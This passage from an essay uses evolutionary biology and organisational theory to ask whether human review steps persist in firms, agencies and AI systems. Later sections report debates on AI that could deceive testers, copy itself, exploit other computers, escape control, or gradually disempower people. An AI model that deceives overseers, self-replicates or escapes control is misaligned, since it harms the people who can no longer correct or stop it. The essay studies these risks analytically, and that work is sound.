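- w is the factor by which the group's total number of offices grows, and w̄ is its average over the groups.
- Δp̄ is the change in the overall share.
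- Cov(w, p) is the covariance between growth and share. It is positive when groups with more checks grow faster, and it measures selection between groups.
- E(w Δp) is the average change inside the groups, with each group's change multiplied by its growth. Here it measures selection inside groups.

At m = 1.5, group A grows by a factor of 1.56 and group B by 1.16, an average of 1.36. (The break-even value of m is also 1.36, by coincidence.) The covariance is 0.06 and the change inside the groups is −0.04, which add up to 0.02. Dividing by 1.36 gives a rise of about 1.5 percentage points, as in the table. At m = 1.3, the covariance is 0.029 and the change inside the groups is −0.037, so the sum is negative.

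Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone and makes no predictions. Critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that it defines selection precisely and corrects an older belief that the group's interest must prevail over the individual's. In the equation, either selection between groups or selection within them can be stronger.

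The equation also cannot show why group A grew. If A grew because its offices were in a booming city, the covariance would be just as large, and the check would spread by luck. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, gives the biological example of a useless gene that spreads because it happens to be common among individuals thriving for other reasons. Anyone who claims that human review survives because it helps firms therefore has to show that the review caused the growth.

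Bacteria can reproduce the office example almost exactly. *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes an experiment with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. "Producers" made a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in all the cells nearby, while "non-producers" benefited without the burden of making it. The researchers grew ten mixtures with different shares of producers in an antibiotic. The producers' share did not rise in any mixture, but mixtures that began with more producers grew much larger. Across the ten cultures combined, the share of producers therefore rose by about 10 percentage points on average. But if the cultures grew until they ran out of room, they all reached similar sizes and the producers' advantage disappeared.

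### Why the gain does not last

The rise in the office example is temporary. If the same groups continue with m = 1.5, the overall share of offices with the check peaks at 53.2% after three rounds, drops below 50% in the seventh, and falls to 38% after ten and 9% after twenty. The share falls because group A comes to contain almost all the offices, and within it the offices without the check still grow faster. The actual decline would probably be faster than this calculation shows, since A's reputation for careful lending would fade as fewer of its offices deserved it.

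Regrouping is one way to preserve the check. Suppose the offices scatter after each round and join new groups of equal size, some with 80% of offices checking and others with 20%. At m = 1.5, the overall share of offices that check then climbs towards about 65% and stays there. Chuang and colleagues did something similar by diluting their bacteria so heavily that only a few cells founded each of 288 new cultures. By chance, some cultures began with mostly producers and others with mostly non-producers. After the cultures had grown in the antibiotic, the researchers pooled them and repeated the process. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% within several rounds.

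Another way is to remove the advantage inside the groups. If a regulator charged offices without the check enough to cancel their savings, all the offices in a group would grow at the same rate. Group A would then need an advantage of only 10%, instead of 50%, to raise the overall share to 51.4% in one round, and further rounds would take the share towards 80%. Gardner concludes that, in biology, groups evolve as if designed for their own success only when something such as genetic identity or the suppression of competition almost completely abolishes selection inside them.

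### Counting members and counting new groups

In the example, a group's success is the number of offices it has, but it could instead be the number of new groups it founds. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished these two approaches in 1988, and biologists now call them multilevel selection 1 and 2.

Gardner repeats an illustration by the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which one group produces twelve offspring in four groups of three and another produces twelve in three groups of four. The two are equally successful by number of members, but the first is more successful by number of groups. Gardner resolves this by weighting each offspring, or offspring group, by its expected contribution to distant generations. Four groups of three therefore count for little if groups of that size usually die out.

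The distinction matters because, in the influential model described in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, a new kind of individual emerges when selection changes from the first type to the second. People usually judge an animal's success by how many young it has rather than how many cells. A firm has moved in the same direction when investors judge it by whether it survives and whether others imitate it, and no longer by how its offices or employees fare.

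### What parts lose when they join a whole

In a transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole that reproduces as one. *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life* (Michod, 2007) lists the levels these transitions have produced: genes, bacteria-like cells, complex cells that contain other cells, multicellular organisms and societies. In Michod's account, fitness, or success in leaving descendants, moves from the parts to the whole. At first, a group does well simply because its cells do well. Later, cells evolve traits that slow their own growth but help the group, and mechanisms that limit competition among them.

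Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object that fitness cannot literally move. Once the sizes of the wholes have settled into a stable pattern, parts and wholes must multiply at the same rate when measured over the same period and in the same environment. For example, if every body has about a thousand cells and the number of bodies doubles in a month, the number of cells doubles too. Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* seemed to show otherwise because evolved groups survived better than their ancestors while their cells multiplied less. But the researchers had measured the groups over a full life cycle and the cells over only part of one. A cell that divides slowly at first may have more descendants later because its group survives.

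This objection seems right about the arithmetic, but although parts still leave descendants after a transition, they can no longer do so on their own. Their "counterfactual fitness", or how well they would do without the effects of living in a group, falls towards zero as the transition proceeds, although Bourrat and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure it.

Parts also become simpler. A free-living cell has to feed, defend itself and reproduce, while a specialised cell in a body can leave most of this to other cells. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) argues that natural selection then removes whatever the cell no longer needs, because maintaining it wastes resources. Red blood cells, which have lost all their internal structures, are an extreme case. An earlier test, *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (McShea, 2002), found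 that free-living complex cells had significantly more types of internal parts than the cells of animals and land plants. Human skills can also fade once a machine takes over, but this happens through lack of practice within a single career, so training could restore them faster than evolution restores a lost cell structure.

A part can lose its independence without losing its abilities. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) distinguishes a living thing's ability to maintain itself from its ability to form a line of descent. A bacterium has both. A virus has descendants but needs a host's machinery, while a sterile worker ant keeps herself alive but leaves no descendants. Worker insects can still forage, build and fight, and in many species they determine which eggs survive. These abilities give them far more influence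 over their colony than a red blood cell has over the body.

### Control that the whole cannot supply

A part may keep some control because the whole cannot exercise it as well from a distance. This is one explanation of why mitochondria still have genes. Human mitochondria use more than a thousand kinds of protein, but their own DNA encodes only 13 of them. The genes for the rest are now in the cell's nucleus.

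The biochemist John F. Allen proposed that these genes stay in mitochondria because each mitochondrion needs to adjust its own energy production. A cell may contain hundreds of mitochondria, and a fault in one of them requires new proteins only there. The nucleus sends proteins to the whole cell, so it could not easily respond to that one mitochondrion, but a gene inside the mitochondrion can.

A rival explanation is that the remaining proteins are hard to transport. Many of them repel water and belong inside a membrane, so if the cell made them outside the mitochondrion, they might get stuck on the way in or end up in the wrong membrane. Some genes also face a coding problem. Animal mitochondria read one of the standard stop codons as an amino acid, so moving a gene with that codon to the nucleus would cut its protein short. The difference in code cannot be the full explanation, because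 plant mitochondria use the standard code and have kept genes too.

Iain Johnston and Ben Williams compared about 2,000 mitochondrial genomes in 2016. The genes most likely to remain were those for strongly water-repellent proteins and for the structural core of the energy-producing machinery. The first finding supports the transport explanation, and the second fits Allen's. Mitochondria-like structures that no longer use oxygen to produce energy have usually lost all their DNA, as either explanation would predict.

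How long a human decision point stays influential depends on which explanation applies. If an official still makes a decision because she can see something on site that a central system can't detect, she has influence for as long as that remains true. If she still makes it only because nobody has found a way to transfer her files, a better file format could end her role.

### Suppressing cheats

Parts can also keep a share of influence by stopping any one of them from taking over. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" in 1971. Normally, each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching any given sperm or egg. Some genes get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, even if this harms the organism. Since the harm affects nearly every other gene, a mutation that suppresses such a gene will tend to spread, and it could arise at any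 of thousands of places in the genome.

*The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024) includes such suppressors among many mechanisms that keep conflict in check. Cells also silence transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, but this can do harm when the silencing spreads to useful genes nearby. Suppression also usually leaves the source of a conflict in place. For example, many other transposons remain after a cell silences one.

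Ants, bees and wasps provide a more visible example. Their unfertilised eggs develop into males, so workers that have never mated can still have sons. Other workers often eat these eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Relatedness, which here means the chance that two relatives share a particular gene through common descent, helps to explain this behaviour. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is 0.25. If the queen mated with one male, the worker's relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.375, so she passes on more of her genes by letting them live. If the queen mated with ten males that fathered equal numbers of workers, the average falls to 0.15, and the worker passes on more of her genes by eating the eggs and raising brothers.

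Policing has a problem of its own, because someone has to pay for it. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, use a formula by the biologist Steven Frank to examine this. Let z be how hard an individual competes and a how much it polices, let Z and A be the group averages, and let c be the cost of policing. An individual's fitness is then

[A − ca + (z/Z)(1 − A)] × [1 − Z(1 − A)].

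The first bracket is the individual's share of the group's resources, and the second is the group's productivity. Suppose Z is 0.5 and nobody polices. An average member has a fitness of 0.5, and one that competes harder, at 0.6, has a fitness of 0.6, a 20% advantage. With policing at 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, the average member's fitness rises to 0.71 and the harder competitor's advantage shrinks to about 11%. But a member that leaves all the policing to others has a fitness of 0.75, higher than that of the members that police. Selection between groups therefore favours policing, while selection within them opposes it, as with the human check.

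Brandvain and Wade also found that selection between groups acts twice as strongly against competition in families of full siblings as in families of half-siblings. Close relatives resemble each other, so families differ more from one another. But less related groups can still evolve more policing, because they have more competition to suppress. Data from wasps fit this pattern.

Worker policing takes away each worker's chance to have sons but gives workers collectively much control over who reproduces. Lenders that want to keep human review could likewise support a rule to stop competitors from dropping it, though each would prefer that others pay to enforce it.

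### Shared fate

If parts can succeed only when the whole does, they gain nothing by cheating. Ågren and colleagues give the example of asexual organisms, in which all the genes pass to the next generation together and there is almost no conflict among them. The same applies to people when rewards depend on a group's results. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* points to team sports and professional organisations, where rewarding groups instead of individuals ties each member's success to everyone else's.

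Animals create a shared fate for their cells in several ways. Each body usually grows from a single cell, so all its cells start out genetically identical. Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become sperm and eggs, so the other cells can't have descendants in the next generation. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, tested both features across 138 species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms. Species that separated their reproductive cells early had more cell types, though this pattern came largely from animals. Starting from a single cell had no detectable effect on the number of cell types.

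Shared fate protects a part's interests but need not give it any influence. The genes in a red blood cell's precursors have copies in the sperm or eggs, so they benefit when the body reproduces, but the red blood cell still has no influence. Shared fate may even make influence less necessary, since a part has little reason to interfere with a whole that already serves its interests. Similarly, an employee who owns shares in a fully automated firm would gain from its success without affecting its decisions, and would have no means of correcting the firm if its interests later diverged from the employee's.

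### Ratchets that make leaving costly

Simple multicellular life evolves easily. It has arisen at least 25 times, and in yeast the loss of one gene's function is enough to make cells form clusters. It should also disappear easily when conditions change. Clustered yeast grew about 10% less well than single cells when researchers stopped selecting for clusters.

*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) proposes two kinds of mutation that prevent a return to single-celled life. One kind helps a cell inside a group but harms it outside. The other makes it less likely that a mutation will turn a group cell back into a single cell. To test the first kind, the researchers simulated populations that repeatedly grew from 100 cells to 100,000, first in an environment that favoured groups and then in one that favoured single cells. The longer a population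 had spent as groups, the more of these mutations it had accumulated, and the longer single cells took to make up 99% of it after the environment changed. In some simulations, single cells became worse off than group cells in both environments, so reverting gave a cell no advantage.

The effect depends on the size of the initial advantage of leaving. When the researchers raised the initial fitness gap between the two forms from 0.1 to 0.5, ratcheting made no visible difference in the time they simulated. The second kind of mutation can spread without any change in the environment, because as long as groups do better, a lineage grows fastest when it stops producing single cells.

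A ratchet keeps a part in place but can reduce its influence. A cell that would die outside the group has to accept whatever the group imposes, because it cannot leave as a self-sufficient cell could. A dependent part has influence only if the whole also depends on that particular part, as with an entrenched component, and cannot grow a replacement. Individual red blood cells are replaceable, for example, because the body makes about two million new ones every second.

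### How much conflict matters

Biologists disagree about how much larger wholes had to suppress conflict among their parts to form. Jacobus Boomsma argued in a 2022 book that conflict played almost no role in the origin of multicellular bodies or of insect colonies with permanent workers. In each case, a potential helper was as closely related to the relatives it would help raise as to its own offspring, so it lost nothing by helping if it could raise even slightly more relatives than offspring.

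Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees about bodies because the cells of an early body were genetically identical, although earlier transitions had already dealt with conflicts among genes and between mitochondria and the nucleus. Bourke disagrees about insect colonies, and analyses three decisions that a young female would face.

A female in an insect colony can stay and help raise siblings, or leave and have offspring. She is related to both by 0.5 on average, so this choice causes no conflict. As a larva, she may also develop into a worker or a queen. If she becomes a worker, another female may reproduce in her place, leaving her with nieces and nephews, related to her by only 0.25 or 0.375, instead of offspring. This puts her in conflict with the adults, but they often control her food and can decide the outcome. Finally, she can keep or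 lose the ability to mate and take over if the queen dies or weakens. Taking over would not reduce her relatedness to the young, but the old queen would get grandchildren instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings.

Bourke expects workers in small colonies to keep the ability to replace the queen as a reserve, because queens there die sooner and fewer rivals compete to succeed them. Bumblebee workers, for example, still have the organ that stores sperm. As a colony grows, each worker's chance of becoming queen shrinks, and selection does little to preserve the ability. In Bourke's account, settling conflicts makes colonies more productive, so they grow, and growth weakens individual workers further. If institutions follow a similar course, people would be most likely to lose their power to take over from a system after a long period of rarely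 needing it.

Conflict can also harm the whole without benefiting any of the parts. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) models two parties that each control some of the mutations affecting an organism and favour different values of one trait. The trait never settles, and it often moves outside the range between the two preferred values, where both parties are worse off. Other traits also suffer, even those on which the parties agree, because single mutations affect several traits. Both parties would do better in the long run by settling on the midpoint, but neither can gain from giving way at the next step.

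The damage was greatest when the parties had equal control and declined as one became dominant, so selection among wholes may favour putting one party in charge. But the model also suggests that both can keep some control with less damage if each mutation affects only one trait. Under that condition, the conflict did not spread, and the traits the parties agreed on reached their best values.

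## Do firms, agencies and AI systems evolve in the sense these theories need?

Unlike organisms and insect colonies, banks and tax offices seldom have offspring that resemble them. The biological findings apply to human review only to the extent that organisations and AI systems also vary, pass on their features, and succeed or fail because of those features.

Variation among firms is easy to find. The economist Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 review of productivity research that a factory near the top of the productivity ranking in a typical US manufacturing industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. These gaps often last for years, so firms in the same business evidently keep working in different ways.

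### What firms pass on

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms inherit routines, which are regular ways of doing things such as hiring staff, setting prices or deciding who gets a loan. Much of a firm's knowledge exists only in its routines, because employees maintain it through practice and often couldn't write it down. A loan officer may know which payslips to check by phone without ever having stated a rule.

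Nelson and Winter also describe routines as truces. For example, a bank's sales staff want loans approved, its risk department wants fewer defaults, and a review step sets the compromise between them. Managers may leave the step alone because changing it would reopen the dispute, even if no other procedure relies on it. The genetic code has no obvious counterpart to this source of entrenchment.

A firm carries its routines from one year to the next and copies them into new branches. Competitors copy them too, usually with more mistakes because they see only part of what the firm does. Employees also take routines when they leave to start their own companies, which gives some firms something close to offspring. The sociologist Damon Phillips studied half a century of Silicon Valley law firms, many founded by people who had left an older firm. When more resources and routines moved to the new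 firm, its chances of survival rose and the parent's fell.

This kind of inheritance is looser than genetic inheritance. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, profitable firms keep their routines and expand, while firms with unacceptably low profits search for better routines by experiment or imitation. A firm can pass on what it has learned, so Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after Lamarck, the biologist who thought animals inherit traits their parents acquired.

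In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They accept that market competition meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but consider it a weak case. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. Companies, however, take ideas from many competitors at once, and designers who partly understand a product can make large changes on purpose.

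The difference affects how a human decision point would disappear. Suppose 50 of 100 equal-sized lenders review every loan. If the lenders without the review grow by 20% and the others stay the same size, the reviewing lenders' share of the market falls from 50% to 45.5%. If instead ten reviewing lenders copy the others and drop the review, the share falls to 40%, although no lender has grown relative to another. In the Price equation, the first change is selection and the second is change within the lenders. Imitation can therefore spread a practice faster than competition could, and before anyone knows whether it is safe, because rivals can see a lender's staff cuts at once but the bad loans may take years to appear.

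### Why selection may favour organisations that hardly change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that established organisations change their basic features as readily as this. Their paper *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) starts from the premise that customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that deliver the same quality each time and can account for how they spent money and reached decisions. An organisation can do this only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. The standard procedures and settled lines of authority that keep a structure stable also make it hard to change. Selection for reliability and accountability therefore favours organisations that resist change.

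Hannan and Freeman argue that organisations change slowly compared with their surroundings. Their main claim is that organisations rarely change their core, which is their stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. New organisations fail more often than old ones because their staff are still learning their roles and outsiders don't yet trust them. Changing the core brings back some of these weaknesses, so an organisation can fail in the attempt even if the new structure would have served it better.

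An invented example shows how long the danger could outweigh the benefit. Suppose an established lender has a 3% chance of failing each year. Reorganising its core raises this to 10% in the first year, 8% in the second, 6% in the third and 4% in the fourth, then lowers it permanently to 1%. It would take about twelve years for the reorganised lender to become more likely to have survived than one that changed nothing.

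Later studies found this pattern in some industries but not others. *Resetting the Clock* (1993), by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett, examined 1,011 Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. Major changes immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, especially if it was old, but the added risk then faded. In 1986, Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker had found more mixed effects among voluntary social service organisations in Toronto, where changes to the core tended to be harmful and more peripheral changes tended to help. Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loan associations found stronger evidence against the theory. After their market changed drastically, associations did better if they moved into new business that built on what they already knew.

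Barnett and Glenn Carroll explained some of the disagreement in a 1995 review by separating the content of a change from the process of changing. A new structure can suit an organisation better while the move to it does damage, and studies that measure only the combined effect will find different results in different industries. It is also uncertain whether reorganising causes failure, since organisations in trouble have more reason to reorganise and would often have failed anyway.

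The risk of removing a human decision point depends largely on whether it belongs to the organization's core. A credit committee that can overrule the head of sales is part of a bank's structure of authority, so abolishing it is riskier than dropping a peripheral check such as a supervisor's initials on an expenses form. Haveman's result suggests that a bank would do less damage by moving its credit officers to work that uses the same knowledge, such as auditing a sample of automated loans, than by abolishing the committee.

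Selection for accountability can also preserve nominal oversight, because a bank may satisfy its regulator with a named, dated approval even if its reviewers have stopped reading the files.

### New firms without the old step

An industry can change even if established firms rarely change their core, as new firms replace them. Suppose 100 equally large lenders have a human review every loan and never drop the practice. Each year 5% of lenders close, and entrants that have never had a human reviewer replace them. If entrants and incumbents are equally likely to close, the share of lenders with human review falls to 60% after ten years and 49% after fourteen. If 10% close each year, the share falls below half after seven years. A researcher who followed only the original lenders would find that none had removed its reviewers.

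Replacement has mattered a lot in some industries. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in US retailing during the 1990s came from new shops, many belonging to national chains, replacing less productive ones. In manufacturing, improvements inside existing factories contributed much more. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) found similar turnover among makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips. When the parts of these machines began to fit together in a new way, the leading firm usually lost its position. Its engineers knew the parts well but had organised their work around the old design.

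An AI-based lender could have the same advantage over a bank whose approvals release money, start insurance and satisfy auditors. It can design those procedures without a human approver from the start, so it has no existing ones to rework. However, its founders may bring human review with them from their previous employer, as the Silicon Valley lawyers brought their routines. A licensing authority can also demand a review before the firm opens. New firms are also fragile, and if lending without review produces heavy losses, many will close before they displace established lenders.

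### Agencies have few rivals

Agencies seldom face competitors that could take over their work. A taxpayer cannot switch tax offices the way a borrower can switch banks, and no entrant can set up a rival passport office. Variation and copying still occur, but differences in performance have little effect on which agencies survive.

Herbert Kaufman traced 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found 148 of them still operating in 1973. David Lewis later counted a wider set and found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997. Their risk of closure rose when political control changed hands, which suggests that many closed because a new government opposed what they did. Selection for political support does not necessarily favour agencies that decide cases well.

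Agencies therefore change their human decision points mainly when a legislature rewrites the rules, a budget shrinks, or officials copy another agency. A slow review can last for decades because no rival agency shows how much delay it causes. The lack of rivals also lets a ministry remove a useful review everywhere at once, leaving no office that kept it for comparison. Selection may still affect agencies indirectly through their suppliers. If software companies compete to sell case-handling systems and ministries buy mostly on price and speed, the systems that require the least work from officials may spread through many agencies.

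### A model of firms that use AI

In *From Firms to Computation*, the computer scientist Michael Harré extends the Price equation to firms that use AI. He adds separate terms for selection among a group's people and among its AI systems, and further terms for how the performance of each relates to the success of the other. A second part of the model describes competition between sets of rules. The success of a set of rules, V, is

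V = αH + βA + γC − c.

Here H is the average performance of people under those rules, A is the average performance of AI systems, and α, β and γ are weights. C is the covariance between the two performances, which is high when people and AI systems do well together. The cost c includes monitoring (by people or software), enforcement, coordination and updating the rules. A set of rules becomes more common at a rate equal to the difference between its V and the average V in the population.

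Suppose a review step adds 0.10 to a firm's performance and costs 0.13 a year. Firms that have it are 0.03 behind the others, and their share falls from 90% to 50% in about 73 years. If better AI reduces the benefit of the review to 0.02, the gap grows to 0.11 and the same decline takes 20 years. If better tools for reviewers instead cut the cost to 0.08, the review spreads. The model gives the same rule as before for when a firm gains by removing a review, but it also shows how fast firms that follow the rule would take over.

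These numbers are invented, because Harré supplies no measured ones. He also leaves open how to measure the terms in his model that link people and AI systems in a real organisation. His version of the Price equation omits changes that members undergo without selection, although he notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds.

The four cases in the paper come from other people's research and illustrate the model without testing it. Two, the body that manages internet domain names and Maine's lobster fisheries, are about shared governance, not AI. The others are algorithmic trading and a scheduling system at Amazon that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts, which company policy technically allowed. Absences, safety incidents and protests followed, and the company abandoned the system. Harré treats the abandonment as selection against a bad set of rules. But it was also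 a decision by managers who had heard complaints, and nobody has shown that Amazon fell behind firms with better schedules.

### Breeders and ecosystems

AI systems fit one requirement better than firms do, because a computer can copy a model exactly. A dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* concerns who decides which copies to make. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Under "breeder" conditions, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Under "ecosystem" conditions, systems succeed through whatever helps them spread in an open environment, and human control erodes.

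The second kind has existed on a small scale for decades. Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, held small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had designed either. A recent system called the Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the breeder end. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants.

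Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between them matters for human oversight. People influence this system through its criteria, but no one has to approve each new agent. They are like a credit officer who sets lending rules but no longer sees the individual loans.

Boudry and Friederich describe today's AI as domesticated. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its breeding. Dogs became gentle because breeders kept the gentle ones, although this process also met every condition for natural selection. Developers likewise discard AI systems that disobey. Competition doesn't necessarily undo this. They point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army may breed AI to kill.

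Müller and his co-authors object that farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which didn't affect the farmers' control over them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which makes systems more likely to deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His example shows that greater skill doesn't automatically make a system try to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and operate other computers, whose overseers also have to understand what a more capable system is doing.

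The two camps also disagree about freely available models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think so many independent users resemble an ecosystem. Boudry compares them to medieval farmers, whose separate choices produced many breeds without a central plan. On either view, customers' choices could remove human review from AI products. If buyers prefer agents that interrupt them less, developers will copy and improve those agents, and permission requests will become rarer even though people made every choice along the way.

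In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic faults. The statistics support this worry. A system that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure may still, at 95% confidence, fail about once in 1,000 uses, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting systems by their behaviour carries risks but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

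He also denies that current models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems too strong for models still under development. Developers keep the versions that pass their tests, so a version that only appears to behave well can become the basis for later ones, whether or not it has any goal of its own. Boudry and Friederich reply to a similar objection that a Darwinian explanation would require such traits to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against them.

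Neither side thinks blind evolution has already taken over. The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The ecosystem scenario would also require copies to survive outside human control, differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and spread faster than people removed them. Incomplete removal could make matters worse by sparing the copies that evade it best, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects some AI to escape human control eventually, but thinks defenders would keep it in check as they do computer viruses. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

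Rana and Singh propose checking each deployment for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can modify them.
- Rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
- It has access to the internet, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

They would also have developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories and model versions, much as breeders keep pedigrees.

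The domestication argument needs people to have real influence over which systems persist. Suppose a company's engineers formally approve every new version of an agent but always accept whichever scores highest on an automatic test. Replacing them with a rule that approves the top scorer would not change which versions are approved. People would still control reproduction through the test, but only for the traits it measures. If software also began to write the tests, people would lose that control too, even if engineers still formally approved each version.

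### Could people and AI become one evolving unit?

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the further possibility that people and AI could together undergo a transition in individuality. In such a union, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) sets out three routes to such a transition.

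| Route | What has descendants? | Is the combination of people and AI an evolving individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems coordinate human affairs | People only | No |
| AI lineages reproduce and form partnerships with people | People and AI, at first separately | Possibly, if their reproduction becomes linked |
| Children receive AI derived from their parents' AI | The combination itself | Yes, if the transfer is reliable |

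Today's large language models roughly fit the first route. They persist and accumulate improvements as developers retrain and update them, but they don't have offspring in the Darwinian sense. They could still change human evolution by affecting whom people meet, what they learn and how they make decisions. Rainey holds that this falls short of full individuality because the combination of people and AI does not reproduce. The first route would come closest to full individuality if institutions allowed people to have children only in connection with a particular AI system.

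The second route resembles the way free-living bacteria became mitochondria, and it would bring similar conflicts of interest. The third needs no change to human genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested that copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's would be enough. Families would then differ in their inherited AI as well as their genes, and selection could act on both together. But human generations take decades, so this could hardly explain changes to approval steps in the next few years.

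Firms could change much faster if AI made them easier to copy. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce, and suggests that AI could change this. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, training methods and decision rules, an owner could copy it to a new place and hire people to fill the remaining roles. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the same idea, though so far it offers only a theoretical argument with preliminary results. Copying a firm is expensive today because someone has to train its staff and transfer its structure, and AI agents could do much of that work.

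Such firms would meet the inheritance requirement far better than today's banks and law firms do. Early design choices would also matter more. If the original firm had a human decision point, each copy would recruit a new person for it, with whatever influence the software allowed. Copies of a firm without one would also lack it unless someone added it.

Hochberg thinks a union of people and AI is not necessarily threatening, since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced stable forms of life. Rainey warns that the lineage that begins a transition may not end up controlling the result. People might resemble mitochondria, essential to the whole but subordinate to the part that controls it. They could also lose influence by the first route, because an AI system can take over decisions without forming a new individual with the people it serves.

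## Does being needed protect people's influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern institutions have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and most need some degree of consent. People influence these institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because an institution that let its people starve would eventually stop working. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

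Replacing people with AI weakens the protection that comes from being needed, even if no AI system seeks power. A government that relies on income tax loses money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or on strike. If it taxed the profits of automated firms instead, it would have less financial reason to care about any of these. Managers and officials would come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resisted would lose ground to those who complied.

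The effects would also spread from one institution to another. Firms that profit from automation can lobby for laws that make it easier, and then have more money for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all ability to command resources, including those they need to survive. They acknowledge that past governments seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they still depended on human labour. But that dependence left people some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, a limit that full automation would remove.

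### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

One objection is that people would still own the automated firms, receive their profits and have political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI may distort the economy less than taxing people, who may work less when their earnings are taxed. Redistribution could then cost the economy less than it does today.

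Kulveit and colleagues reply that people cannot count on one institution to protect them from another when both are changing in the same direction. Property and voting rights depend on courts, police and legislatures, and the owners of automated firms would be increasingly able to influence all three. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, see a similar danger if machines make human expertise economically worthless. The main problem would then be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely.

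*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats this as a bargaining problem. What an AI gains from trading with people falls to zero as it stops depending on them. Bargaining protects people only while the AI's losses from doing without them and from a conflict add up to more than the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 10% of all resources, and the AI would lose the equivalent of 7% without them and another 5% in a conflict. The total of 12% is enough to protect them. If better robots cut the first loss to 2%, the total falls to 7%, which is not enough.

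Economic growth may not solve this, even if it makes people cheap to support, because people need land, food and energy, and an AI that wants the same resources could outbid them. The paper accepts that laws would protect people if those laws still had force after people lost their leverage. Much of the disagreement is about whether such laws can exist. Constitutions protect people with little bargaining power, such as prisoners and the very old, but other people enforce these protections, and most of them expect to grow old themselves.

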